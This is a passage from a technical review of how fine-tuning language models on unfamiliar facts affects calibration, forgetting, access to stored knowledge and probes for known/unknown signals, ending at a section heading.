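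After fine-tuning, the answer probability improved in all nine cases. The probe got worse on NQ-Open, got better on TriviaQA and had mixed results on SQuAD. Before fine-tuning, the probe did better than the answer probability in eight of the nine cases. Afterwards it did better in only two, although several of the gaps are tiny.

After fine-tuning, the output of these models became more informative about errors, often matching or overtaking the probe. This counts against the view that information about uncertainty always remains in the hidden states but is missing from the output. Some probes also improved, which counts against the view that fine-tuning always erases the internal signal.

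The same models almost stopped declining questions. On NQ-Open, the original Llama model declined 106 of 1,805 questions, and the LoRA version declined three. A model can stop saying that it doesn't know while its probabilities become more useful for detecting wrong answers. This is consistent with a change in answering policy, but the detection scores exclude declined questions, so the two versions were scored on slightly different sets of questions.

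The researchers attribute the gains to more uniform answers and do not claim that fine-tuning made the models more aware of their uncertainty. A model that has not been fine-tuned may answer sometimes with a name and sometimes with a paragraph, so its samples can differ in form even when they agree on the fact. To test this explanation, the researchers gave the original Llama model examples of short answers in the prompt. On NQ-Open, the standard deviation of answer length rose from 5.0 to 9.0 tokens, and detection did not improve. On SQuAD, it fell from 4.7 to 2.4 tokens, and detection improved. The test was small and used only one model, but it offers an explanation that requires no change in what the model represents.

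Better detection also does not indicate the level of confidence, since AUROC does not measure it. For Llama on NQ-Open, the study reports that the share of wrong answers given with high confidence fell from 34.7% by up to five percentage points. But "high" meant above that model's median, so a general rise in confidence would not show in this percentage.

The training questions mixed known and unknown facts, and the researchers did not separate the two. The models' low accuracy on NQ-Open suggests that many of the facts were unknown. But training lasted only one pass through the questions, and Gekhman and colleagues found that models learn few unknown facts that early in training.

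### When the training facts are sorted

In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) used SliCK to divide questions from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, into known and unknown. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on six equal-sized mixtures, ranging from entirely unknown to entirely known, and got a result that contradicts the simple expectation.

Calibration was best after training on unknown facts alone and got worse as the share of known facts grew. The pattern held on two other sets of questions. Accuracy and confidence rose together during training on unknown facts, but during training on known facts, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing.

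On questions from outside the training domain, the model trained on unknown facts was also better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. After 600 steps, its AUROC was 0.85, against 0.77 for the model trained on known facts, which had an average confidence above 85% for both right and wrong answers.

The training loss helps explain this. When the model already gives the right option most of the probability, further training can reduce the loss only by pushing that probability closer to 1. On an unknown question, the training answer contradicts the model's first choice, so the model learns that its preferences are often wrong. Kang and colleagues' result on blind guesses is consistent with this, since spreading probability evenly over the letters is well calibrated when the model doesn't know the answer.

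Wang and colleagues based a remedy on this difference. During training, they treat an example as known if its loss is below a threshold that they keep updating, and they penalize excess confidence on those examples only. On OpenBookQA, one version cut the ECE from 11.2% to 2.5% and kept accuracy at about 85%. Applying the penalty to every example, or to a random selection of the same size, lowered accuracy. Removing a quarter of the known examples improved calibration on one data set but worsened it on OpenBookQA.

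This experiment does not show that training on unknown facts is safe. A multiple-choice model must pick an option, so the experiment did not test whether it would decline an open question. Shen and colleagues' models stopped admitting ignorance after training on facts they could not have known, which can happen even when a model still spreads its probability over many possible answers. "Unknown" is also used more loosely here, because some science questions require reasoning, and a model may fail them without lacking any fact.

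If training on known facts produces more overconfidence than training on unknown ones, a rise in output confidence after ordinary fine-tuning is poor evidence that unknown facts caused it, though this inference is common.

### Overconfidence before fine-tuning begins

All these comparisons use the original model as the reference point, but Zucchet and colleagues show that it may already be overconfident on questions about unknown facts. While training small models on invented biographies, they also tested the models on 16,000 people who never appeared in the data.

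They compared the loss on these unseen people with a no-knowledge baseline, the loss of an ideal model that predicts each answer at its overall frequency and has no information about any individual. With 200 equally common birthplaces, the ideal model gives each a probability of 1/200, and its loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. A model that puts 80% on one town chosen at random and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of about 6.9. Neither model has any information about the person, so a loss above the baseline indicates unjustified confidence.

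Early in training, the models' loss stayed at the baseline for both people in the training data and unseen people. Then the models began to learn facts about the people in the data, and at about the same time their loss on unseen people rose above the baseline. By then, they tended to invent facts about unseen people, such as birthplaces, though with less confidence than when they recalled facts they had learned.

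Gradually adding people during training hardly changed the overconfidence. This suggests that it wasn't just a result of the artificial setting, in which the same people keep returning and a model has little reason to expect new ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found much better calibration in large base models, but they averaged over multiple-choice questions, which could hide overconfidence about obscure people.

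A before-and-after comparison can mislead in two ways if the starting model is already overconfident. Researchers may find that confidence on unknown people hardly rises and conclude that fine-tuning did no harm, when confidence was too high from the start. Or they may find that a fine-tuned model assigns high probability to invented birthplaces and blame fine-tuning for a fault that came from pretraining. Measuring the original model against a no-knowledge baseline would guard against both errors.

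Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on people who were unknown to it by construction. Its loss on these people started above the baseline, and it needed many steps to correct its false confidence before it learned much about them. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that unknown facts can limit overconfidence, at least early on. The reported fine-tuning curves cover only the people the model had learned earlier and the newly trained ones, so they don't show whether the correction carried over to people it had never been trained on.

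## Forgetting caused by overlap between new and stored facts

Zucchet and colleagues' small models lost most of what they knew about the earlier people as they learned about new ones. A habit of answering everything doesn't obviously explain that loss. Kaplan and colleagues make the strongest case that fine-tuning on unknown facts also damages recall, and they attribute the damage to similarity between new and old names.

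In their baseline experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts known to the model and 8,000 unknown to it, classified with SliCK. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell from 93% to 78%. The fall began only after an epoch or two, when the model had learned the question format and was starting to learn the unknown facts, and it stopped once the model had learned nearly all of them. It did not occur when training used only known facts.

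The researchers also tried updating only parts of the network, using the same training examples. The feed-forward layers in the table sit between the attention layers and process each token separately.

| Part updated | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention layers | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Output half of the feed-forward layers | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Input half of the feed-forward layers | 24.2% | 88.3% |
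| All feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 78.0% |

All five models were trained on the same unknown facts, so exposure to them was not enough to cause forgetting. Models that learned more of the unknown facts forgot more of the known ones, which is consistent with Gekhman and colleagues' findings in PaLM.

Training on known facts alone still reduced accuracy on WeaklyKnown facts, which the original model rarely produced, from about 16% to 5%. Accuracy on these facts stayed near 14% when training included unknown facts.

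### Three explanations and what each predicts

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations of the forgetting. The behavioural explanation is that fine-tuning rewards an answer to every question, so the model increasingly gives answers that aren't based on its stored knowledge. They take this to predict similar damage from any unknown facts, whatever the names in them look like. If the cause is limited capacity, new facts replace old ones when the model runs out of room, and the damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts. If the cause is interference, new facts disrupt stored facts that have similar internal representations, and the damage should depend on how similar they are.

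The best evidence for the capacity explanation comes from Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a tiny model on 17,000 tokens per parameter, which nearly filled its capacity, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. It could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as training penalised changes in its predictions on text it had generated itself.

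Marek and colleagues estimate that modern language models can store 2 to 4 bits per parameter, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters can hold at least 3 billion bits. Picking one of 200 countries takes about 7.6 bits. Storing which country each of a million places is in would therefore take under 8 million bits, or about 0.25% of that capacity. The model could run out of room for these facts only if it was already almost full.

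### Invented place names and random identifiers

To separate the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one to a real country. One set of names combined pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena. The other set was random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question was always which country the place is in. The number of new facts ranged from a thousand to a million.

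The model learned all the invented facts in every case. When the invented places had name-like names, accuracy on held-out known facts dropped by several points at the smallest scale and by 39 points at a million facts. With random identifiers instead of names, it dropped by 0 to 4 points at every scale. Replacing the real countries used as answers with invented ones or random labels made little difference. At a million facts, accuracy still dropped by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with identifiers.

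The researchers then made two intermediate sets by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like invention with pieces of identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the model's hidden states for each set and those for real cities (1 means two states point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated). They also trained a linear probe to recognise cities. The last column shows the drop after training on 10,000 facts.

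| Type of name | Similarity to real cities | Probe's probability of "city" | Drop on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

These results are strong evidence against limited capacity as the cause of forgetting, because storing the answer to a fact about an identifier takes as much capacity as storing the answer to a fact about Bergadena. In *MIXSD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute forgetting to training answers that come from people or other systems and differ from what the model would write. That may contribute in general, but it can't explain the difference between the two main sets, which used the same kinds of answers.

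A behavioural explanation could still fit these results. The prefix "Loc_" is an easy cue, so the model could learn one way of answering for identifiers and keep another for ordinary names. An invented name like Bergadena has no such cue, so a habit of guessing about invented towns could spread to real ones. Each identifier piece added to a name strengthens the cue, so this version of the behavioural explanation would also predict the graded results. Kang and colleagues found that fine-tuned habits can depend on the question in this way: their models' answers changed with how familiar the question was.

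Hidden states give some help here. Kaplan and colleagues measured how far the state at the last token of each held-out name moved during training, in the middle layer of the network:

drift = average of (1 − cosine similarity between the state before training and the state now)

Drift rose to about 5% within the first epoch for both kinds of name, as the model learned the question format. It stayed there for identifiers but rose to about 11% for name-like inventions. This extra drift occurred at the name itself, whereas a change in how the model responds would more likely appear later in the prompt, close to the answer. The extra drift is therefore modest evidence that learning an invented name like Bergadena disturbs the representation of real places.

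### Why learning Bergadena can displace Milan's answer

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model's store of facts as an associative memory, an approach they take from *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024). Each subject x has a key k_x, which is the model's internal representation of the name. Each answer y has an output direction u_y. The memory is the sum of all the stored pairs, and the model gives the answer with the highest score:

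W = Σ u_answer(x) · k_xᵀ

s_y(x) = u_yᵀ · W · k_x

The keys are not perpendicular to one another, so a question about one subject also picks up a little of what the memory holds for similar subjects. One training step on "Bergadena is in Greece" adds

ΔW = η · (u_Greece − ū) · k_Bergadenaᵀ

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives each country. The effect on Milan is

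change in s_y(Milan) = η · [u_y · (u_Greece − ū)] · [k_Bergadena · k_Milan]

The first bracket depends only on the answers. The second is the overlap between the two keys, which determines how much of the change carries over to Milan.

Suppose the output directions are perpendicular and of length 1, η is 1, and the overlap is 0.7. Suppose also that the model initially gives Bergadena a 5% chance of being in Greece and a 35% chance of being in Italy. The step raises Greece's score on Milan by 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.67 and lowers Italy's by 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.25, so Italy's lead over Greece shrinks by about 0.9. If the lead was 2, training on three such invented towns in Greece is enough to make the model place Milan there too. With an overlap of 0.1 and the same starting probabilities, it would take 16 towns.

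Most new facts point to other countries, so their effects on Milan partly cancel. The remaining disturbance grows with the square root of the number of facts, which gives a rough rule for forgetting a stored fact h:

chance of forgetting h ≈ g( m_h / (η · √(S_h / d)) )

S_h = number of new facts × their average squared overlap with h

Here m_h is the lead of the right answer before fine-tuning, d is the length of the key, and g is a decreasing function. A hundred times as many new facts produce ten times the disturbance. Facts with a small lead should be the easiest to lose. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that accuracy in three models fell by 18 to 21 points on facts the original model answered correctly only under some prompts, compared with 11 to 13 points on reliably known facts.

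Independent work supports the general idea. Zucchet and colleagues reproduced the rapid loss of old facts in a network with a single hidden layer and no attention, trained only to match keys to answers. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues proved, for a simpler loss function, that fine-tuning on a few examples disturbs other behaviour by at least an amount determined by a geometric measure of overlap.

However, the measured similarities don't fit the rule well. Using the values in the table, S_h is about 1,000,000 × 0.45² ≈ 200,000 for a million identifiers and 10,000 × 0.71² ≈ 5,000 for ten thousand name-like places. The identifiers should therefore cause much more forgetting, but the drop was at most 4 points with identifiers and 10.3 with name-like places. Kaplan and colleagues present their formula as a guide to which conditions cause more forgetting, and here it gets the order wrong. Much of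 the similarity between hidden states is probably common to all names and does little lasting harm. If so, forgetting depends on how much two names overlap beyond that common part.

A common component might do little lasting harm because, according to Palit and colleagues, the shift it causes shrinks once the model has learned the new facts. They tested this in OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, by tracking its recall of facts it already knew while teaching it new ones with different answers. When they assigned companies and cities at random to invented people, recall of the old facts collapsed, recovered as the model learned the new facts, and then slowly declined.

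When the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, the model never recovered its recall of the old facts. Palit and colleagues suggest that the common shift stays useful here because the kind of product gives a clue to the kind of manufacturer. With both sets of new facts, they restored most of the lost recall by removing the strongest single direction from every weight update. Removing a random direction of the same size made no difference. Some of the forgetting in the experiments with invented places may likewise be a loss of access to facts the model still stores.

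### Why self-distillation reduces the loss

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the forgetting with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving away from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on known facts for one epoch, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the "teacher". They then trained the "student" on known and unknown facts with the loss

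L = L_task + λ · τ² · KL(teacher ‖ student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities have moved from the teacher's on the training examples. The weight λ was 1. The temperature τ, which sharpens or flattens both sets of probabilities before the comparison, was 0.5.

The student still learned 93.4% of the unknown facts, compared with 94.6% under ordinary fine-tuning. Its accuracy on held-out known facts ended at 90.8%, about 2 points below the peak instead of 15. Methods that restrict changes to the weights, including LoRA, ended between 80% and 84% at their best settings.

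The associative-memory formula suggests why penalising changes in the output works better than penalising changes in the weights. The model forgets that Milan is in Italy when the score for Greece rises relative to the score for Italy, which is the kind of change an output penalty discourages. The training data include real cities with keys similar to Milan's, so keeping the scores steady on those cities also helps to protect Milan. A penalty on weight changes treats equally large updates for Bergadena and for an identifier the same way, although only the Bergadena update does much damage.

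In another test with 10,000 name-like places, the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most likely tokens at each position. Forgetting fell to about 3 points, nearly as low as with the full penalty. When they used 76 random tokens instead, forgetting stayed at about 10 points. Self-distillation also kept the drift of held-out names near 5%, the same level as with training on identifiers.

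This success is consistent with interference but can't prove it, because a penalty on output changes would also limit the spread of a tendency to guess. Shen and colleagues used a similar penalty in training, which helped preserve their model's admissions of ignorance.

Self-distillation also reduced forgetting on more ordinary data. After Qwen 2.5 1.5B trained on 15,000 general instructions from the Alpaca data set, accuracy on held-out facts ended 7.4 points below its peak with ordinary fine-tuning and 1.7 points below with self-distillation. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) also reports much less forgetting with a different teacher, the same model with a worked example in its prompt. Marek and colleagues almost eliminated forgetting by applying a KL penalty to text the model had generated, although a model close to capacity still could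 not learn anything new without losing old knowledge.

### What the identifier test leaves open

The held-out test had no questions for which "I don't know" was the correct answer, so a model could get a perfect score and still name a country for every invented town.

The identifier result is therefore evidence against a behavioural explanation of forgetting, at least one that predicts the same damage from all unknown facts. A behavioural explanation could still explain why the model confidently answers questions it could never answer correctly.

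Recall and willingness to decline can change by very different amounts. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) describes adding 150 new facts to Llama 3.1 8B along with examples of declining to answer. When the share of those examples rose from 10% to 50%, the model declined nearly 53% more, while accuracy on general questions fell by only 6.2%. *Stick to What You Know* tests factual accuracy and refusal separately, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions in the refusal test. Adding a refusal test to the identifier experiment would show whether a model that had forgotten almost nothing had also stopped declining, provided the starting model declined unfamiliar questions.

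The associative-memory formula predicts that fine-tuning will make a model somewhat less likely to answer "I don't know" about unfamiliar names. Suppose a chat model gives "I don't know" a probability of 0.5 for each invented town in its training data. Learning one town's country then lowers the score of "I don't know" on a new, unfamiliar town by 0.5 × η × the overlap between the two names. Over many examples, the changes to the scores of different countries partly cancel, but every example lowers the score of "I don't know". Kaplan and colleagues prove that one-sided effects like this stay small, but their proof assumes that no single answer starts with substantial probability across many of the new names, and "I don't know" would violate that assumption.

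If this is right, overlap between names is one way a habit of answering spreads, and the behavioural and interference explanations are partly compatible. One testable prediction is that a model trained on random identifiers should decline questions about unfamiliar towns more often than a model trained on invented names that resemble real ones.

### Could interference blur a known/unknown signal?

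Interference could make a signal based on the strength of the top answer lower for known places and higher for unknown ones, which would reduce its AUROC. For Milan, new facts erode Italy's lead over other countries. For an unfamiliar town, no country starts far ahead, but the same random changes can give one a clear lead by chance. Signals that respond to the name itself, such as the latents found by Ferrando and colleagues, might be less affected.

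The geometry of the hidden states gives mixed evidence. A shift common to all the hidden states would not by itself change a probe's ranking. But Kaplan and colleagues found that training on name-like places also moved held-out names relative to one another. The similarity between pairs of these names changed by about 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation. This movement could damage the ranking, but only if it affects the direction the probe reads.

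The average similarity between known names and newly learned ones also fell by about 0.09. This is some evidence against the idea that fine-tuning makes unknown names look like known ones. However, the measure covers the whole hidden state, so it could hide a move towards "known" along one direction. The model had also learned the new facts by then, so a more relevant comparison would use names it was never taught, which this analysis did not include.

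*Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), which studies an image model, describes two ways to lose a feature that may apply here. New features can leave an old one with less room in the hidden state, or later layers can stop reading it correctly. If a known/unknown signal had less room, even a newly trained probe would be worse at separating known from unknown questions. If later layers misread the signal, a new probe could still separate the questions while the model answered as though the signal were absent, which would amount to a changed answering policy.

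Invented names also make this harder to measure. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tested a familiarity signal in Bielik, a family of Polish language models. The signal separated famous athletes from obscure real ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97, but it also separated obscure real athletes from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.82. A probe trained to distinguish real cities from invented ones like Bergadena could therefore score well partly by detecting made-up names, and it might still do so after fine-tuning had weakened any signal of what the model knows.

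## Weakened access to stored facts: attention and internal directions

A model that stops answering a question correctly may have lost the fact, or it may still store the fact but fail to retrieve it when asked. The damaged-recall hypothesis covers both cases. To show that a model has only lost access, researchers have to recover the answer with a change that doesn't itself contain it, such as a different prompt or a fixed edit to the hidden states. If they fail, the fact may be gone, or a different change might have worked.

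Fine-tuning can also lower a model's score by changing how it words or formats its answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on multiple-choice medical questions. Its score on open trivia questions then fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, but it could still pick the right answers to the same questions from a list about as often as before. Of 300 questions that the model had answered correctly only before fine-tuning, 77% now got a reply that was too wordy or in the wrong format to match the expected answer. With four examples in the prompt, the model again answered 90% of the 300 correctly. The studies below train and test their models on answers in the same format, which makes such misleading drops in score less likely.

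### Latents that follow the share of unknown facts

Dimakopoulos and colleagues looked for directions in the hidden states that change steadily as the training data contain more unknown facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on seven training sets of equal size, in which 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% of the facts were Unknown. They used six training lengths, from an early stopping point to 50 epochs, which gave 42 versions of each model. The search for latents then had four steps:

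1. Run the same questions through every version and split the middle-layer hidden states into latents with an existing sparse autoencoder.
2. Average each latent's activity over the training lengths, which leaves seven numbers, one for each share of unknown facts.
3. Keep the latent if two statistical tests agree that the seven numbers rise or fall steadily.
4. Repeat this on 1,000 random resamples of the questions, and keep only latents that are among the 1,000 largest changes every time.

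A latent with average activities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3 would show a steady rise, but one with 0.2, 1.9, 0.4, 1.5, 0.3, 1.8 and 1.3 would not, although it starts and ends at the same values as the first. Between 160 and 713 latents per model passed in each direction, at most 2.2% of the total.

A steady trend in a latent doesn't show that it affects the answers, so the researchers tested this by steering the worst version of each model, trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone. They tried adding and subtracting each candidate latent's direction, and tuned the strength for the most promising ones. As a control, they steered with latents that showed no trend, and this mostly lowered accuracy.

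### How much steering recovered

The table shows accuracy on the questions used to choose the latents and their strengths.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on known facts only | 33.3% | 36.0% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuned on unknown facts only | 17.8% | 19.1% | 15.7% |
| The same, with the best single latent steered | 23.8% | 22.7% | 21.9% |
| Share of the gap closed | 39% | 21% | 38% |

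The paper reports gains relative to the unsteered accuracy, so its 33% gain for Llama is an increase of six percentage points. With the same steering strengths, the average relative gain across twelve latents was 21% on a separate test set, compared with 23% on the original questions.

The model fine-tuned on known facts also got right between 72% and 87% of the answers that steering corrected, depending on the latent. Random corrections would produce a much lower share, because the accuracies in the table imply that this model correctly answered at most 45% of the questions that the damaged model got wrong.

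Steering adds the same vector for every question, so the vector can't contain hundreds of different answers. If the steered model now gives the right capital for one country and the right record label for a singer, that information must come from its weights. This is good evidence that some of the facts were still stored, although a fixed vector can also make some answers more likely regardless of the question.

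That possibility matters because the gains came largely from questions with few plausible answers. For the best latent in each model, questions about countries and capitals account for 52% to 60% of the corrected answers. Two of Llama's most effective latents respond to places in ordinary text. If the original model often guesses "United States", few of its Unknown facts will have that answer. Training only on Unknown facts could teach it to avoid that guess, and steering could bring the guess back. The model fine-tuned on known facts would share many of these lucky guesses. Comparing how often each country appears in the answers before and after steering would show how much of the recovery comes from lucky guesses.

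Steering also didn't simply reverse what fine-tuning had done. In Llama and Mistral, the latent that gave the largest gain became less active as the share of unknown facts rose, yet the gain came from reducing its activity further. The effective interventions moved the hidden states 1.9 to 4.1 times as far as fine-tuning had. Subtracting the whole average shift between the models trained on known and unknown facts raised accuracy in all three models, but mostly by less than steering a single latent did. Dimakopoulos and colleagues therefore don't claim that these directions are the mechanism of forgetting.

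Palit and colleagues have better evidence about why the facts become inaccessible, because they restored most of the lost recall in OLMo 2 1B by removing part of the weight update. They attribute the slow decline that remained to small changes specific to each fact, which build up during training and don't reverse. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts. But once the model had partly learned them, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit did more than undo the training. In this model, fine-tuning seems to have caused a large loss of access to stored facts and a smaller loss of the facts themselves.

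### Less attention to the name

A model can also fail to retrieve a stored fact because it makes less use of the name in the question. Each attention head gives every token so far a weight. The weights add up to 1 and determine how much each token contributes to the head's output. To answer "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", the model has to use the name, since the other words indicate only that the answer is a field of study.

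*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* measured how this changes in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, using 3,000 invented people. The model first learned the biographies of 2,000 of them. The researchers used half of these people as a source of known facts for fine-tuning and kept the other half for testing. The remaining 1,000 supplied unknown facts. In each run, the researchers fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes but made every training fact about one attribute unknown.

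| Attribute made unknown | Accuracy on it with known training facts | Accuracy on it with unknown training facts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 54.9% | 25.2% |
| Year of death | 65.0% | 32.2% |
| Major | 51.9% | 24.4% |
| University | 44.2% | 17.9% |

The model had learned the facts about the test people before fine-tuning, but its accuracy on the affected attribute more than halved each time. Accuracy on the other attributes fell by at most about three points. On real questions from Wikidata, accuracy fell from 19.9% to between 14.3% and 17.9%. Larger models were no less affected, with the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen losing 81% and 74% of their accuracy on the affected attribute.

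The researchers then added up the attention weights on the name at the point where the model produces the first token of the answer. The total was highest in layers 12 to 24 of 28. As the share of unknown facts rose, this total and accuracy both fell, and more attention went to the rest of the question.

Attention to the name fell much faster when the researchers removed known facts about the affected attribute than when they kept them, and so did accuracy. Some of the difference may come from having so few examples of the attribute, because the researchers deleted the known facts without replacing them.

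To test whether the change in attention causes the errors, the researchers added a penalty during fine-tuning:

L = L_task + 25 · L_KL

The L_KL penalty measures how far the attention layers' outputs have moved from their values before fine-tuning. With the penalty, accuracy fell much less on the affected attribute and on the Wikidata questions. But attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further than without it, so reduced attention to names can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. The penalty restricts everything the attention layers pass on, so it may have protected recall in some other way.

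In a small transformer, Palit and colleagues traced the shared shift mostly to the weights that determine what attention heads output. The weights that determine where the heads attend contributed little. This also suggests that reduced attention to the name is not the cause, and it may be a symptom of changes in how the model represents the name.

### Late known facts and reworded questions

The biography study also tested a repair called KnownPatch. The researchers trained the model on unknown facts about all four attributes, then finished with a batch of known facts that made up 20% of the training data. Accuracy on the test people came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and attention to names recovered too. Mixing the same known facts in from the start worked less well. A final batch that made up only 5% of the data also helped, and so did one that left out an attribute.

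The test people did not appear in the final batch, so the model could not have relearned their birth years or universities from it. If the earlier training had erased those facts, training on known facts about other people could not have restored them.

Rewording the question gives similar evidence. The researchers trained the model on reasoning questions about unknown people, such as which field a person's major belongs to. They then asked about people the model knew, varying the wording and meaning of the questions separately. Accuracy fell relative to a model trained on known facts.

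| Test question compared with the training question | Shared tokens | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same question | 100% | 25.6% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.8% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.6% |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.7% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.9% |

Asking for the academic discipline of someone's major requires the same stored fact as asking for its field, but the damage was much smaller when the wording changed. The model had evidently kept many of the majors but had trouble using them to answer questions that resembled the training data. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) reports a related result, in which a model could retrieve newly learned facts through one form of request but not another. A small amount of training on the failing form improved retrieval even for facts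 that had never appeared in that form.

These findings don't fit a complete erasure of the facts. Nor do they fit a change in answering policy alone, if that means the model only starts answering questions it used to decline, because it also gets known facts wrong. But since wording matters, a broader change in policy could explain these errors too. Training on unknown majors may teach the model to produce a plausible major whenever it gets a certain kind of question, and this habit could then override the majors it has stored for other people.

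### Hidden knowledge without this kind of fine-tuning

A gap between what a model stores and what it produces is not, by itself, a sign that training on unknown facts has damaged it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured such a gap in ordinary chat models that they had not fine-tuned at all. They defined knowledge of a question by how well a score ranks the possible answers:

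K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) ÷ (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

A score can be external, such as the probability the model gives to an answer, or internal, such as the output of a linear probe on the hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge if an internal score gives a higher K than every external one.

The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions and added the correct answer if the model had never produced it. They trained the probe on separate questions that shared no people, companies or other entities with the test questions, so that it couldn't learn the test facts during training.

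One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The researchers show six candidate answers, two correct and four incorrect, which make eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking the answers by the model's probabilities put the correct one higher in 3 of the 8 pairs, asking the model to judge each answer did so in 5, and the probe did so in all 8. The probe's top answer was "Volvo Buses", which the model never produced in 1,000 attempts.

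On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score. The difference was 57% for Gemma 2 9B, 48% for Mistral 7B and 14% for Llama 3 8B. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never produced it. Recognising an answer among candidates is easier than recalling it, so the probe doesn't show that a better prompt would have made the model generate "Volvo Buses".

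These chat models had already been post-trained, possibly on unknown facts. The researchers suggest that post-training could create hidden knowledge by concentrating probability on one answer or by favouring fluent answers over accurate ones. Measuring K in the matching base models would test this. Researchers studying fine-tuning on unknown facts also need to measure the gap beforehand, or they may attribute an existing weakness to the new training.

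### What weaker attention could do to a known/unknown signal

None of these fine-tuning experiments measured a known/unknown signal. Dimakopoulos and colleagues did not compare their latents with the known-entity latents that Ferrando and colleagues found, and their base models had not been trained to decline questions. Still, the fall in attention suggests an untested prediction. A model has to start declining where its answer begins, and information about whether the name is familiar reaches that position through attention. If the model attends less to the name, less of this information should arrive.

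Suppose that the signal at the start of the answer is

signal = a · f + noise

where a is the share of attention on the name, f is the familiarity of the name, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Let f be +2 for known names and −2 for unknown ones. If fine-tuning halves a from 0.4 to 0.2, the group averages move from ±0.8 to ±0.4, and the AUROC falls from 0.99 to 0.87. The familiarity of the name itself hasn't changed, so a probe placed on the name would work as well as before.

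Two research groups could then reach different conclusions about the same model. A group that probed at the start of the answer would see signs that the known/unknown signal had weakened, while a group that probed at the name would see signs that the signal had survived but the model was failing to use it.

Causation could also run in the other direction. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the activation of the latent for unknown names, attention to the name fell. Fine-tuning might therefore reduce attention by making every name look less familiar. If so, a probe on the name would score known people as less known, which is the opposite of the shift that would explain confident answers about unknown people. This could be tested directly on the invented biographies by fitting probes at both positions before fine-tuning and applying them unchanged afterwards.

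## What a probe can and cannot show about belief

Suppose researchers fine-tuned a chat model on unknown birthplaces, and a probe still classed "Where was Michael Batkin born?" as unknown while the model confidently named a town. A successful probe shows only that the hidden states contain some information that separates known from unknown questions. That information might have little to do with the model's own memory, and the model might not use it, so the probe's result isn't enough to show that the model still believes it doesn't know the answer.

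Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out when an internal representation should count as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on it. For example, economists can offer a person bets, but a language model can't collect winnings and may not want them. Its hidden states, however, can be inspected completely. Herrmann and Levinstein also reply to sceptics who argue that a model can't have beliefs because it only predicts text. They say that tracking the truth may be one way to predict text well, but leave open whether any model does this.

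They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent across a statement, its rewordings and its negation.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it when producing its output.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe detects belief. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a type of probe that scored over 80% on common facts. When they added negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had learned something that merely coincided with truth in the original sentences.

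A signal must meet a stricter standard of accuracy to count as a belief about the model's own ignorance. It has to track what this particular model can answer, not the wording of the question or how hard most models would find it. It should also fit the model's other behaviour, for example by staying the same when someone rewords the question and showing more confidence when the prompt supplies the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) rose when they put the relevant Wikipedia article in the prompt.

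### Recall and truth

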